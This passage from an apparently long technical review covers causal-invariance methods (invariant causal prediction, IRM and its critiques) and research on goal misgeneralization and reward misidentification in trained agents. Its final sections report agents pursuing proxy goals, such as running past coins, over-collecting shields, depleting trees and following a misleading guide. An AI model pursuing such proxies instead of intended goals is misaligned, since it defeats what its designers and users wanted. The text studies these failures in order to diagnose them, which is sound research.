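| X1 and X2 | (X1 + X2)/2 | (X1 + X2)/2 | 1/2 in both | passes |

The slope on X2 rises because Y varies more in the second environment, so more of the variation in X2 comes from Y rather than noise. Only X1 appears in both sets that pass, so the method correctly returns X1 alone.

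Someone who just wanted to predict Y in these environments would use both variables, which halves the variance of the error. But the resulting equation would be wrong about interventions. It implies that raising X2 by 2 would raise Y by 1, when that would not change Y.

The set with both variables passes because neither environment changed how Y produces X2. In a third environment where the noise in X2 had variance 3, the best prediction would be 3/4 × X1 + 1/4 × X2, and this set would fail too. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) distinguishes two requirements for the environments. They must shift the causes enough that any set omitting one fails, and they must change how the outcome produces its effects enough that any set including an effect fails. If both requirements are met, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no effect of the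 outcome.

Disturbing only the effects isn't enough to find the causes. If X1 had the same variance everywhere and only the noise in X2 changed, Y would have the same distribution in every environment. The empty set would then pass, and the method would return no causes.

### Coins and level ends

The same method can apply to an agent's target. In the following illustration, which is not a published experiment, the outcome is the agent's final position, and the candidate causes are the positions of the coin and the level's end.

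Suppose an agent runs to the end of every level and ignores coins. We first watch it in two environments, one with short levels and one with long levels. In both, the coin is always at the end. Then we add a third environment where the coin can be anywhere.

| Set | First two environments | All three environments |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | fails | fails |
| Coin | passes | fails |
| Level end | passes | passes |
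| Coin and level end | passes | passes |
| Reported cause | none | level end |

In the first two environments, the coin and the level's end predict the final position equally well. Since each passes alone, no variable appears in every passing set, and the result is inconclusive. Moving the coins in the third environment resolves this. If the agent had been going for coins, the first two environments would have given the same results, but the third would have left the coin as the reported cause.

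An empty answer can still be informative. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) look for defining sets. A defining set is a group of variables such that every passing set contains at least one of them, and this would no longer hold if any variable were removed from the group. In the first two environments, the coin and the level's end form a defining set, so we can be confident that at least one of them is a cause, but we can't tell which.

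Heinze-Deml and colleagues found a real case of this in United Nations data on fertility, using continents as environments. Infant mortality and under-five mortality are highly correlated, and each of the three sets that passed contained one or the other. The two rates therefore formed a defining set, although the method identified no causes. For Nigeria in 1993, the models that passed gave different predictions for a change in only one of the rates, but all of them predicted higher fertility if both rose.

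A cause of the agent's final position isn't necessarily its goal. If a ball rolls until it hits the end wall, its final position also depends on where the level ends. To show that the end of the level is the agent's target, we would still need evidence that the agent gets there despite disturbances, as Flint's definition requires.

### What an empty answer can mean

With only one environment, the answer is always empty, because the empty set passes. In principle, adding environments can't hurt, but it helps only if they change the right things.

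Suppose an engineer puts a thermostat's sensor in a chamber and records how much heat the thermostat calls for. The engineer controls the chamber's temperature, so the heater can't affect it. The basic method doesn't allow loops through the outcome, so it can't be used on a thermostat that is heating its own room. The chamber's temperature affects the sensor's reading, which affects how much heat the thermostat calls for. If the environments differ only in the chamber's temperature, the temperature and the reading each pass the test alone, so the method reports neither as a cause. If the engineer added an environment in which the sensor is warmed directly, the method would report only the reading as a cause.

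*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) gives a general rule for which direct causes the method can find with unlimited data. The method finds a direct cause if the environments act directly on that cause or on another cause of the outcome that it directly influences.

They propose an alternative that gives fuller answers. It takes every passing set that would fail if any member were removed, and reports all the variables in these sets. In the chamber, it would report the temperature and the reading. Both are causes of the heater's output, but only the reading is a direct cause.

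This alternative assumes faithfulness, which roughly means that variables are independent only because of how causes connect them, never by coincidence. Coins that always lie at the end of the level violate this assumption. The alternative would then return both the coin and the level's end as causes, even for an agent that ignores coins. The original method's guarantee doesn't need faithfulness, so that method returns no cause here instead of a wrong one.

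Weak shifts and small samples also tend to produce empty answers. In the worked example, the two slopes on X2 differ by about 0.17. With 20 observations in each environment, the standard error of that difference is about 0.13, so X2 would often pass on its own. X1 would usually pass too, and when both pass, the method returns no variables.

An answer can also be empty because no set passes. We should expect this if the intervention in some environment acts on the outcome itself. In the coin example, this could happen if the agent kept learning and changed its goal between environments. For cases where researchers suspect a few environments have this problem but don't know which, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting any set that passes when some small number of environments is left out.

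The right response to an empty answer therefore depends on which sets passed. If many passed, more varied environments may help. If none passed, the outcome's own mechanism may have changed, or an important cause may be missing from the list.

### Causes that nobody listed

A hidden variable that affects both the outcome and one of its causes can make the true set of causes fail the test, because the noise is no longer independent of the causes. Peters and colleagues prove that, assuming faithfulness, every variable the method reports is still a direct or indirect cause of the outcome. They therefore expect hidden variables to make the method miss causes more often than report false ones.

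Coinciding variables are again an exception. If the agent runs until it hits a wall that always stands at the level's end, and the wall isn't listed as a candidate, the method wrongly reports the level's end as the cause. The method would return an empty answer if both were listed, but it gives no such warning when the wall is missing from the list.

### Curved relationships and unrecorded changes

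A linear test may also reject the true causes when their effect isn't linear. For example, a straight line wouldn't fit the maze agent's conditional goal, "the cheese if it is close, otherwise the corner".

Heinze-Deml and colleagues show that this can break the guarantee. In one of their examples, Y = X1 + X1²/2 + ε₁, and Y in turn affects X2, which works out to X1² + ε₁ + ε₂. Combining the equations gives

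*Y = X1 + X2/2 + (ε₁ − ε₂)/2*.

The two noise terms are normally distributed with equal variances, which makes the last term independent of X1 and X2. A linear test therefore accepts X1 and X2 together. It rejects X1 alone, because a straight line misses the curve by different amounts when X1 shifts. The method then wrongly reports X2, an effect of Y, as a cause. This happens only when the numbers are finely tuned.

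The nonlinear version that they found most robust fits a flexible model to all the data, then tests whether the errors have the same distribution in each environment. It had trouble finding the causes when there were more than two. Also, no useful test of this kind keeps its stated error rate without further assumptions. Patel tried two natural designs that should have wrongly rejected 5% of sets, but one wrongly rejected 49% and the other wrongly rejected all of them. With tests like these, the method's 95% guarantee would not hold.

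Researchers can sometimes create environments by dividing ordinary data. Peters and colleagues divided 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college, and looked for causes of getting a degree. Test scores and having a father without a degree were the only variables with a significant effect, though this result could not be checked. The division must not depend on the outcome or anything the outcome affects. For example, sorting an agent's runs by whether it got the coin would invalidate the guarantee.

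In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017) extended the linear method to cases where conditions change over time but nobody records when. They test directly whether the relation between a set of variables and the outcome stays the same over time, and the guarantee still holds. They warn that it may not hold if researchers guess the environments from the data and then apply the original method. Their version can also detect causes that act within a single time step, which economists' usual approach of predicting one series from another's past generally cannot. But conditions must change at some point, because otherwise the empty set of variables passes the test, so the method identifies no causes.

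### The number of sets

The number of sets doubles with each added candidate, so ten candidates give 1,024 sets and twenty give more than a million. The search can stop early if the empty set passes, or if two sets with no members in common both pass, because the answer must then be empty. But to confirm a cause, researchers have to check every set, unless they narrow down the candidates first or assume there are only a few causes.

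A better algorithm probably can't avoid this in general. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any set of useful predictors has the same linear relation to the outcome in two environments. If the conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, no algorithm can solve every such problem in a reasonable time. The method also needs a list of variables to start from. Raw images don't provide one, so later methods try to learn suitable features.

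### Gene deletions in yeast

In their main application, Peters and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment was 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other came from 1,479 strains, each with a different gene deleted. For each gene, they asked which other genes' activity affects its own. They narrowed the candidates to ten and tested only sets of up to three, which left 176 sets per gene.

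The researchers also used the deletions to check their predictions. To test whether gene A affects gene B, they left the strain without A out of the analysis, then looked at B's activity in that strain. They counted a prediction as correct if B's activity fell in the highest or lowest 1% of the range for ordinary yeast. They also left out any strain without B, since deleting B is an intervention on the outcome.

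Six of the method's eight checkable predictions were correct. Random guessing would have been right about 9% of the time, and no alternative method got more than two of its top eight predictions right. The result depended somewhat on the settings. When the requirement that at least one set fit the data well was relaxed, 9 of 21 predictions were correct.

At the chosen error rate, the method had at most a 1% chance of making even one mistake if all its assumptions held. Two apparent mistakes in eight therefore suggest that some assumption failed, perhaps because of hidden variables or nonlinear effects. The check may also have been wrong, since it relied on a single measurement for each pair and a deletion may have disturbed other genes. The method also found very few of the effects. About 9% of roughly nine million pairs met the criterion for an effect, though some did so by chance.

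## Learning features and rewards that hold in every environment

Invariant causal prediction starts from a list of candidate variables, which a photograph doesn't provide. Suppose a program has to tell cows from camels, and most of its training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. It may learn to recognise the landscape and then fail on a cow at the beach. It should use the animal's shape instead, but no fixed set of pixels contains the shape, because the pixels that show a cow in one picture may show grass in another. Text has the same problem, since the twelfth word of one sentence has nothing to do with the twelfth word of another. There are also far too many sets to test. Even a 14-by-14 image with two colour channels has 392 numbers and so 2³⁹² possible sets.

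*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that learns suitable features and checks their invariance at the same time. The method needs to know which environment each example came from. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is unstable, and a program should ignore it. Researchers commonly pool and shuffle their data before training, which discards this evidence.

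### One rule for every environment

In invariant risk minimization (IRM), a program has two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write R_e for the average error in environment e. Ordinary training chooses Φ and w to make the total error as small as possible. IRM does the same, but under a condition:

*minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must also be the best classifier for Φ in each environment taken separately.*

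Grass is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in the other, so a representation that encodes the landscape needs a different classifier in each country and fails the test. A representation that encodes the animal's shape passes if shape is equally good evidence in both.

This is a two-level problem, since checking the condition means solving another minimisation for every environment. For practical use, Arjovsky and colleagues fix the classifier at the number 1, let Φ produce the prediction directly, and turn the condition into a penalty:

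*Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]*.

The slope is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the worked example from the previous section, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. A program that predicts Y as 3/4 × X2 incurs a penalty in both environments, because its predictions would be best if multiplied by 8/9 in the first and by 10/9 in the second. A program that predicts Y as X1 incurs none.

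But a program that predicts Y as (X1 + X2)/2 also incurs no penalty and has lower error, so IRM would choose it. Invariant causal prediction avoids X2 here because it reports only the variables that all the passing sets share. IRM returns the most accurate predictor that passes, so it can rely on X2, an effect of Y, without any warning until someone adds an environment that changes how Y produces X2.

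### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a program using only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

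| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network relied mainly on colour. The IRM network scored 17 points lower than the ordinary network in training but 50 points higher in the test, which brought its results fairly close to those of a network that received no colour information.

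The comparison was uneven, however. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried many random settings for IRM and kept the network that did best when the test environment was included, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image collections, hiding each environment in turn and testing on it. On the coloured digits, the average accuracies were:

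| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| By accuracy on spare images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| By accuracy on a training environment left out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| By accuracy on images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage only in the last row. This makes sense, because a network that uses colour is more accurate on spare images from environments where colour is a good guide, so choosing settings by that accuracy favours networks that use colour. To choose settings that make the network ignore colour, the experimenter needs examples in which colour and shape predict different labels, but could then also just train on those examples.

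Across all seven collections, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used spare training images to choose the settings. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way they chose the settings. They attribute ordinary training's strong results to larger networks, varied copies of the training images and careful tuning. These results aren't decisive evidence against invariance, because the other six collections mostly change how the pictures look, for example from photographs to cartoons. They probably don't change which features indicate the label, so IRM has little to correct.

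### How many environments it takes

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) asked when IRM would find the right features with unlimited data. They distinguish invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, from environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. If the input is a linear mixture of the two, IRM's best solution uses the invariant features alone if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

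With fewer environments, misleading features can be combined so that their changes cancel. Suppose grass is a strong sign of a cow in the first country and a weak one in the second, and the reverse is true of bright daylight. Their sum may then be equally good evidence in both countries. A program that uses this sum along with the shape meets IRM's condition and makes fewer errors than one that uses the shape alone. In a third country where both signs were weak, the sum would be weaker evidence, so the program would no longer meet the condition. Ruling out such combinations of 100 misleading features would take at least 101 environments. Colour is the only misleading feature in the coloured digits, which may be why two training environments were enough.

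Arjovsky and colleagues had no guarantee for nonlinear representations, and Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM can fail badly with them. They construct a program that uses only the invariant features on inputs like those in training, and all the features on anything else. It has a tiny penalty and matches the ideal program on nearly all the training data. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like a program trained the ordinary way. If the misleading correlations reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong about 97.5% of the time or more.

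This program resembles the agent that switches goals under a purple sky. The earlier reply was that training wouldn't select for a switch it never used. That reply is weaker here, because a few unusual training examples do trigger the second rule, and using every feature reduces the error on them. Still, the theorem shows only that such a program exists and scores well on IRM's objective, not that training would usually produce one.

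### A gap between the ideal and the practical version

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that doesn't depend on the number of features. They reduced the coloured digits to two signals, shape and colour, each of which is +1 or −1, as is the label. Shape matches the label 90% of the time everywhere. Colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% in the test. When the shape is +1, the three methods predict:

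| Method | Prediction if colour agrees | Prediction if colour disagrees | Loss in training | Loss in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. Its penalty measures only whether scaling all the predictions together would reduce the loss, so errors on different inputs can offset each other. In the first environment, the average label is 0.95 when shape and colour are both +1, and 0.38 when the shape is +1 and the colour −1. The practical version's predictions are slightly too high in the first case, which is more common, and much too low in the second, so the errors balance. They also balance in the second environment. The ideal condition would reject this program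 because it requires each prediction to match the average label in every environment.

Adding training environments doesn't help if colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits coloured this way, practical IRM did about as badly as ordinary training, though not worse.

Small errors in the data can also make IRM fail. In one example with three environments, a version of IRM that exactly enforces the scaling condition predicted zero for every input after the signals' error rates changed by at most half a percentage point. The practical version is less sensitive to such errors if λ isn't too large, but nobody had a principled way to choose λ.

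### Repairs

One response, from Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, was to penalise the variance in average error between training environments. On the coloured digits, a program that uses only colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while one that uses only shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. A large enough penalty therefore favours shape, even though using shape causes more errors in training.

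The method works less well when some environments are noisier than others. Suppose a program estimates cows' weights, and one farm has inaccurate scales. The correct program will have larger errors on that farm, so the penalty may favour a program that makes the errors more equal by doing worse on the other farms. IRM doesn't have this problem, because the best prediction rule is the same on every farm. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge the disadvantage, but found that their method did better when the mix of inputs also changed between environments. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) alters the penalty slightly to give it a firmer theoretical basis. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that their negative results extend to this whole family of methods.

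Another repair addresses cases where the right feature completely determines the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) notes that this is normal when people label pictures, since they go by the animal and not the background. Suppose shape and background are each 0 or 1, with 1 for a cow's shape, and the label always equals the shape. A program could compute 3 × shape + 2 × background and answer "cow" whenever the total exceeds 2.5. It would make no mistakes in any training environment, however often shape and background disagreed, so even infinitely many environments of this kind would not rule it out. But if a new environment had a background value of 2, the program would answer "cow" even when the shape was 0.

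Ahuja and colleagues therefore also penalise the amount of information in the representation. The total above can take four values and the shape only two, so the penalty favours using the shape alone. They prove that the penalty helps if the right features take the same range of values in training and in use. If the ranges differ, no method can guarantee success on such tasks.

This case is especially relevant to agents because their rewards often depend only on what happens, such as whether they get the coin. The difficulty did not show up in the original coloured digits because a quarter of their labels were wrong. In a variant where the shape carried all the available information about the label, IRM did no better than ordinary training.

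Results also depend on the method used for the minimisation. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), which proposes a different condition, reports a test loss of 0.73 for ordinary training on one version of the coloured digits. IRM scored 0.47 with one optimisation method and 0.69 with another, the same loss as a program that always rated both labels equally likely. The paper's own method scored 0.29 at best, and an ideal reference model scored 0.24.

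### Invariant learning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still trying to fix IRM. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that the penalty used in practice does not reliably produce invariance and that networks can overfit to a few training environments. It proposes extrapolating the penalty as if the environments had been more varied. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) notes that data often lack environment labels and describes a method that learns a division into environments from side information, such as when or where each example was collected.

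Other researchers use IRM mainly as a point of comparison. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes it as an approximation of true invariance and calculates how badly its predictions could do in a new environment. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from different sources, cites a 2021 case study in which IRM was little better than ordinary training at judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to the library's review, IRM's performance depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the misleading correlation is, which limits its advantage on real data.

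New variants continue to appear, including *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026). The idea of using differences between environments to detect unstable features has survived the criticism. But seven years after IRM was proposed, it still can't be trusted to remove misleading features when applied to images or text.

### Copying a symptom of the expert's action

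Agents that learn by imitation face a similar problem. In the simplest form of imitation learning, a network is trained to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts several seconds, so if the light is on at one moment, the driver will probably be braking at the next. In a recording of 1,000 moments with ten stops, a network that brakes whenever the light is on would be wrong only at the start and end of each stop, so it would be right 98% of the time. But if it drove the car, it would never start to brake, because the light comes on only once the car is braking.

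The light is an effect of the expert's action, as X2 is an effect of Y. De Haan and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call this mistake causal misidentification. They propose the following remedy:

1. Turn the raw observations into separate features, such as the road ahead and the light.
2. Train a single network that can act on any subset of these features.
3. Try some of these policies in the environment, or ask the expert what to do in selected situations, and use the results to find the right subset.

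Letting the policies drive is an intervention, because the light then depends on the policy's actions instead of the expert's. The policy that uses only the light soon fails to stop, which no amount of recorded driving would have shown. De Haan and colleagues saw signs of the problem in realistic tasks but tested their solution in simpler settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that these settings had a misleading feature added on purpose.

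Later methods need less interaction but more prior knowledge or help. The copycat paper deals with networks that see several past moments and learn to repeat the expert's previous action. Because this misleading cue is known in advance, the method can correct the network from recordings alone. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state and uses the results to mask misleading observations, without asking the expert or knowing the reward. On two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a robot arm, it performed almost as well as a policy from which the researchers had removed those observations by hand. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to guide the network's attention.

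*CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the bowl and grasp beside it, which works in every training run. The misleading feature here, the bowl's position, is not an effect of the robot's action.

### Rewards that fit the wrong feature

Instead of copying actions, a program can learn a reward function from people's preferences. Someone watches two recordings of a robot, A and B, and picks the better one. The program usually assumes that

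*P(person prefers A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))*,

where R(A) is the total reward in recording A, and looks for the reward function that best explains all the choices. If the person prefers recordings in which the gripper ends up near the cup, and the cup always stands beside the bowl, then a reward for being near the bowl explains the choices almost as well.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such mistakes systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. According to a survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), they used three robot tasks and found that the wrong reward could persist even with many comparisons. They also varied the kind of training data, the size of the reward model and how they generated preferences. Demonstrations intended to teach made learning more efficient, but every way of collecting preferences was prone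 to the problem. Irrelevant features that happened to correlate with the reward, inconsistent preferences and information missing from the reward model's inputs all made it worse.

Training a robot on the learned reward can make a small mistake much larger. The training pushes the robot toward whatever scores highest, which takes it into situations unlike those the person compared. For example, it might hover over the bowl and ignore the cup. Tien and colleagues found that robots trained this way typically scored high on the learned reward but low on the true one.

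Using several demonstrators may help. Suppose one person wipes the counter before making coffee and another doesn't. A reward for wiping explains only the first person's behaviour, while a reward for filling the cup explains both. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applies the invariance principle to inverse reinforcement learning. Ovinnikov and colleagues believe they are the first to do this to recover rewards for later use, and they report that agents trained on the recovered rewards did well after the environment changed.

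However, the demonstrators have to differ in where they keep the cup and the bowl. If everyone keeps them side by side, adding more people won't separate the two. The demonstrators also have to share the goal. If one of them really values a clean counter, looking for a common reward would remove part of what that person wants.

### The intended reward and the agent's goal

Most of these methods are meant to identify which features predict the reward that people intend. Identifying those features doesn't necessarily show which goal a trained agent pursues, or vice versa. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) accordingly distinguishes reward confusion (causal confusion in learning a reward) from goal misgeneralization.

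In CoinRun, the reward function was correct, yet the agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. A method that recovered this reward function perfectly would have given the same rewards in training, so it could have produced the same agent. Applying invariance to the agent's own training might have helped, but only if some levels had the coin somewhere other than the end, and ordinary training on enough of those levels may also work.

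An agent can also learn a better goal than its reward function specifies. Suppose the coffee robot's learned reward depends on the bowl, but the robot trains only in kitchens where the cup stands beside the bowl. The robot might learn to go for the cup, perhaps because the cup is easier to see. Inspecting the reward function would then suggest the wrong goal. To find out which goal the robot learned, someone would have to move the bowl away from the cup and watch where the robot reaches.

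## Game-playing agents that learned the wrong one of two matching goals

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. One of their four tests was moving the coin in CoinRun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses their coin agent to explain the problem.

The agents saw only the screen and usually trained on 100,000 generated levels. The experimenters then put them in altered levels of a kind they had never met:

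| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the right end | coin anywhere reachable | generally ran past it to the end |
| First maze | cheese in the upper right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
| Second maze | a yellow line | a yellow gem and a red line | went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

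The agents remained competent in all four tests. The CoinRun agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, and the maze agents still found their way around walls.

In Keys and Chests, the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This suggests it was responding to the sight of a key rather than to what keys are for. Langosco and colleagues think agents tend to learn a proxy when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or when they achieve it more often.

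The second maze is different because neither choice is clearly wrong. The object that earned the reward in training was a yellow line, so the reward didn't favour shape over colour, and the agent's choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines. The 89% comes from 102 runs and leaves out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

A few exceptions in training can change what an agent learns. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the CoinRun agents ran past it much less often, and a larger share of such levels helped more. In the first maze, the agents' reliance on the corner was harder to change. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even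 though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

### What the missed coin leaves open

An agent that ignores coins still bumps into some of them, so the number it collects doesn't show on its own whether it is seeking them. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed it less often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, however, the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The first result is consistent with a weak preference for coins, but the second makes even a weak preference unlikely.

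The missed coin also doesn't show whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just heading right. Langosco and colleagues used some levels with a wall that the character could walk through. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but theirs kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. This favours "keep moving right" over "reach the wall". A level like C in the first section, where the agent has to turn back to reach the end, would test "keep moving right" more directly.

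The same levels revealed a mismatch between the agent's actor, which chooses the moves, and its critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. During training, the actor shifts toward moves that turn out better than the critic's estimate. After training, the critic's estimates have no effect on the moves.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin would have been in training, but the actor kept running.

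The researchers concluded that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. Someone inferring the agent's goal from its value estimates would have predicted that it would stop at the end wall. But the critic's training had never included anything beyond an end wall, so its lower estimates there may only reflect an unfamiliar scene.

None of this shows whether the agent could recognise a coin away from the wall. *Goal Misgeneralization* tries to address this by adding to the definition a condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Provisionally, this means it could learn to do so with little extra training compared with training from scratch. The 2% result isn't quite the right evidence for this, because those agents saw moved coins throughout their training. A direct test would be to train a finished agent briefly on moved coins and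 see whether it learned to collect them much faster than a new network.

### Goals or fixed reactions

Running past the coin is goal misgeneralization only if the agent's behaviour is still directed at something. Langosco and colleagues test this by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. On the first, the path comes from an agent with some goal R. On the second, it comes from a "device" d, which follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it senses. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so they average over them:

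*p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ|R) η_agt(R)* and *p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ|d) η_dev(d)*.

Here η is the probability of each goal or device before anyone sees the path. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the test and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation than the second.

They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were squares of the grid, and a device could sense only whether the square in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The scores below are negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation:

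| Path | Score as an agent | Score as a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets the one route it knows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison correctly separates an agent that goes to the wrong place from one that has lost its way. But this was an easy test, because the researchers made the paths themselves as ideal examples of each kind. The answer also depends on which goals and devices the comparison includes. Devices that could sense their position in the grid might explain the walk to the usual place better than the ones included here. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for goals, and that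 the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments.

The same framework can use Bayes' rule to estimate which goal an agent has, but it can't separate goals that make the observed path equally likely.

### Goals that separate without an experimenter

In CoinRun, someone had to move the coin to separate the two goals, but an agent can also separate two goals through its own actions. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a grid world where an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but each one destroys a monster that touches the agent.

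One agent trained in games of 25 steps, where monsters were almost always present and collecting shields made sense. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. It ended up with more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step games. Its goal seemed to lie somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters".

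The agent's training contained enough information to tell these goals apart, since apples earned points and shields never did. But favouring shields too much lowered the score only slightly in the first 25 steps. Training in 100-step games fixed the problem because those games included enough time without monsters.

In another grid world, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and new trees grow more slowly when few are left. The agent never stops learning, and the world never resets. While the agent was still bad at chopping, getting faster was always an improvement, so the same changes served both the goal of chopping as fast as possible and the goal of chopping sustainably. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree. Under the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree is about 9% when one tree is standing and one in a million when none is. The agent earned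 almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it never recovered.

The researchers' next example, which they did not design to go wrong, uses an agent that another team had built to learn from watching others. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game, and in training it often had a guide that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than if it had moved at random.

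The agent's input included its own rewards, so in principle it could have noticed the penalties and started looking for the right order. But following the guide had always worked in training, so the agent had little reason to learn to do that. It still found its way around obstacles, so its skills were intact. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of competence.

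A system can learn the wrong goal even when it learns from examples instead of rewards. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then asked suitable questions about expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a pointless question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was. All ten examples had fitted both "ask for any unknown values" and "ask at least one question".

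These cases show that the failure can happen in many settings, but not how often it does. The researchers acknowledge that they designed many of these cases to produce the failure.

### Which goal an agent learns

Two goals that earn the same reward in training may not be equally easy to learn. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this bias in 108 maze agents.

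Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Ninety-six of the 108 agents then trained a second time, with a red or black object as the goal. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in training, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

The agents had trained with only one object in the maze, so their choices between two could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. They assumed that the scores determine the agent's choices by the same formula that links rewards to people's preferences in the previous section. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent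 preferences that nobody had trained directly.

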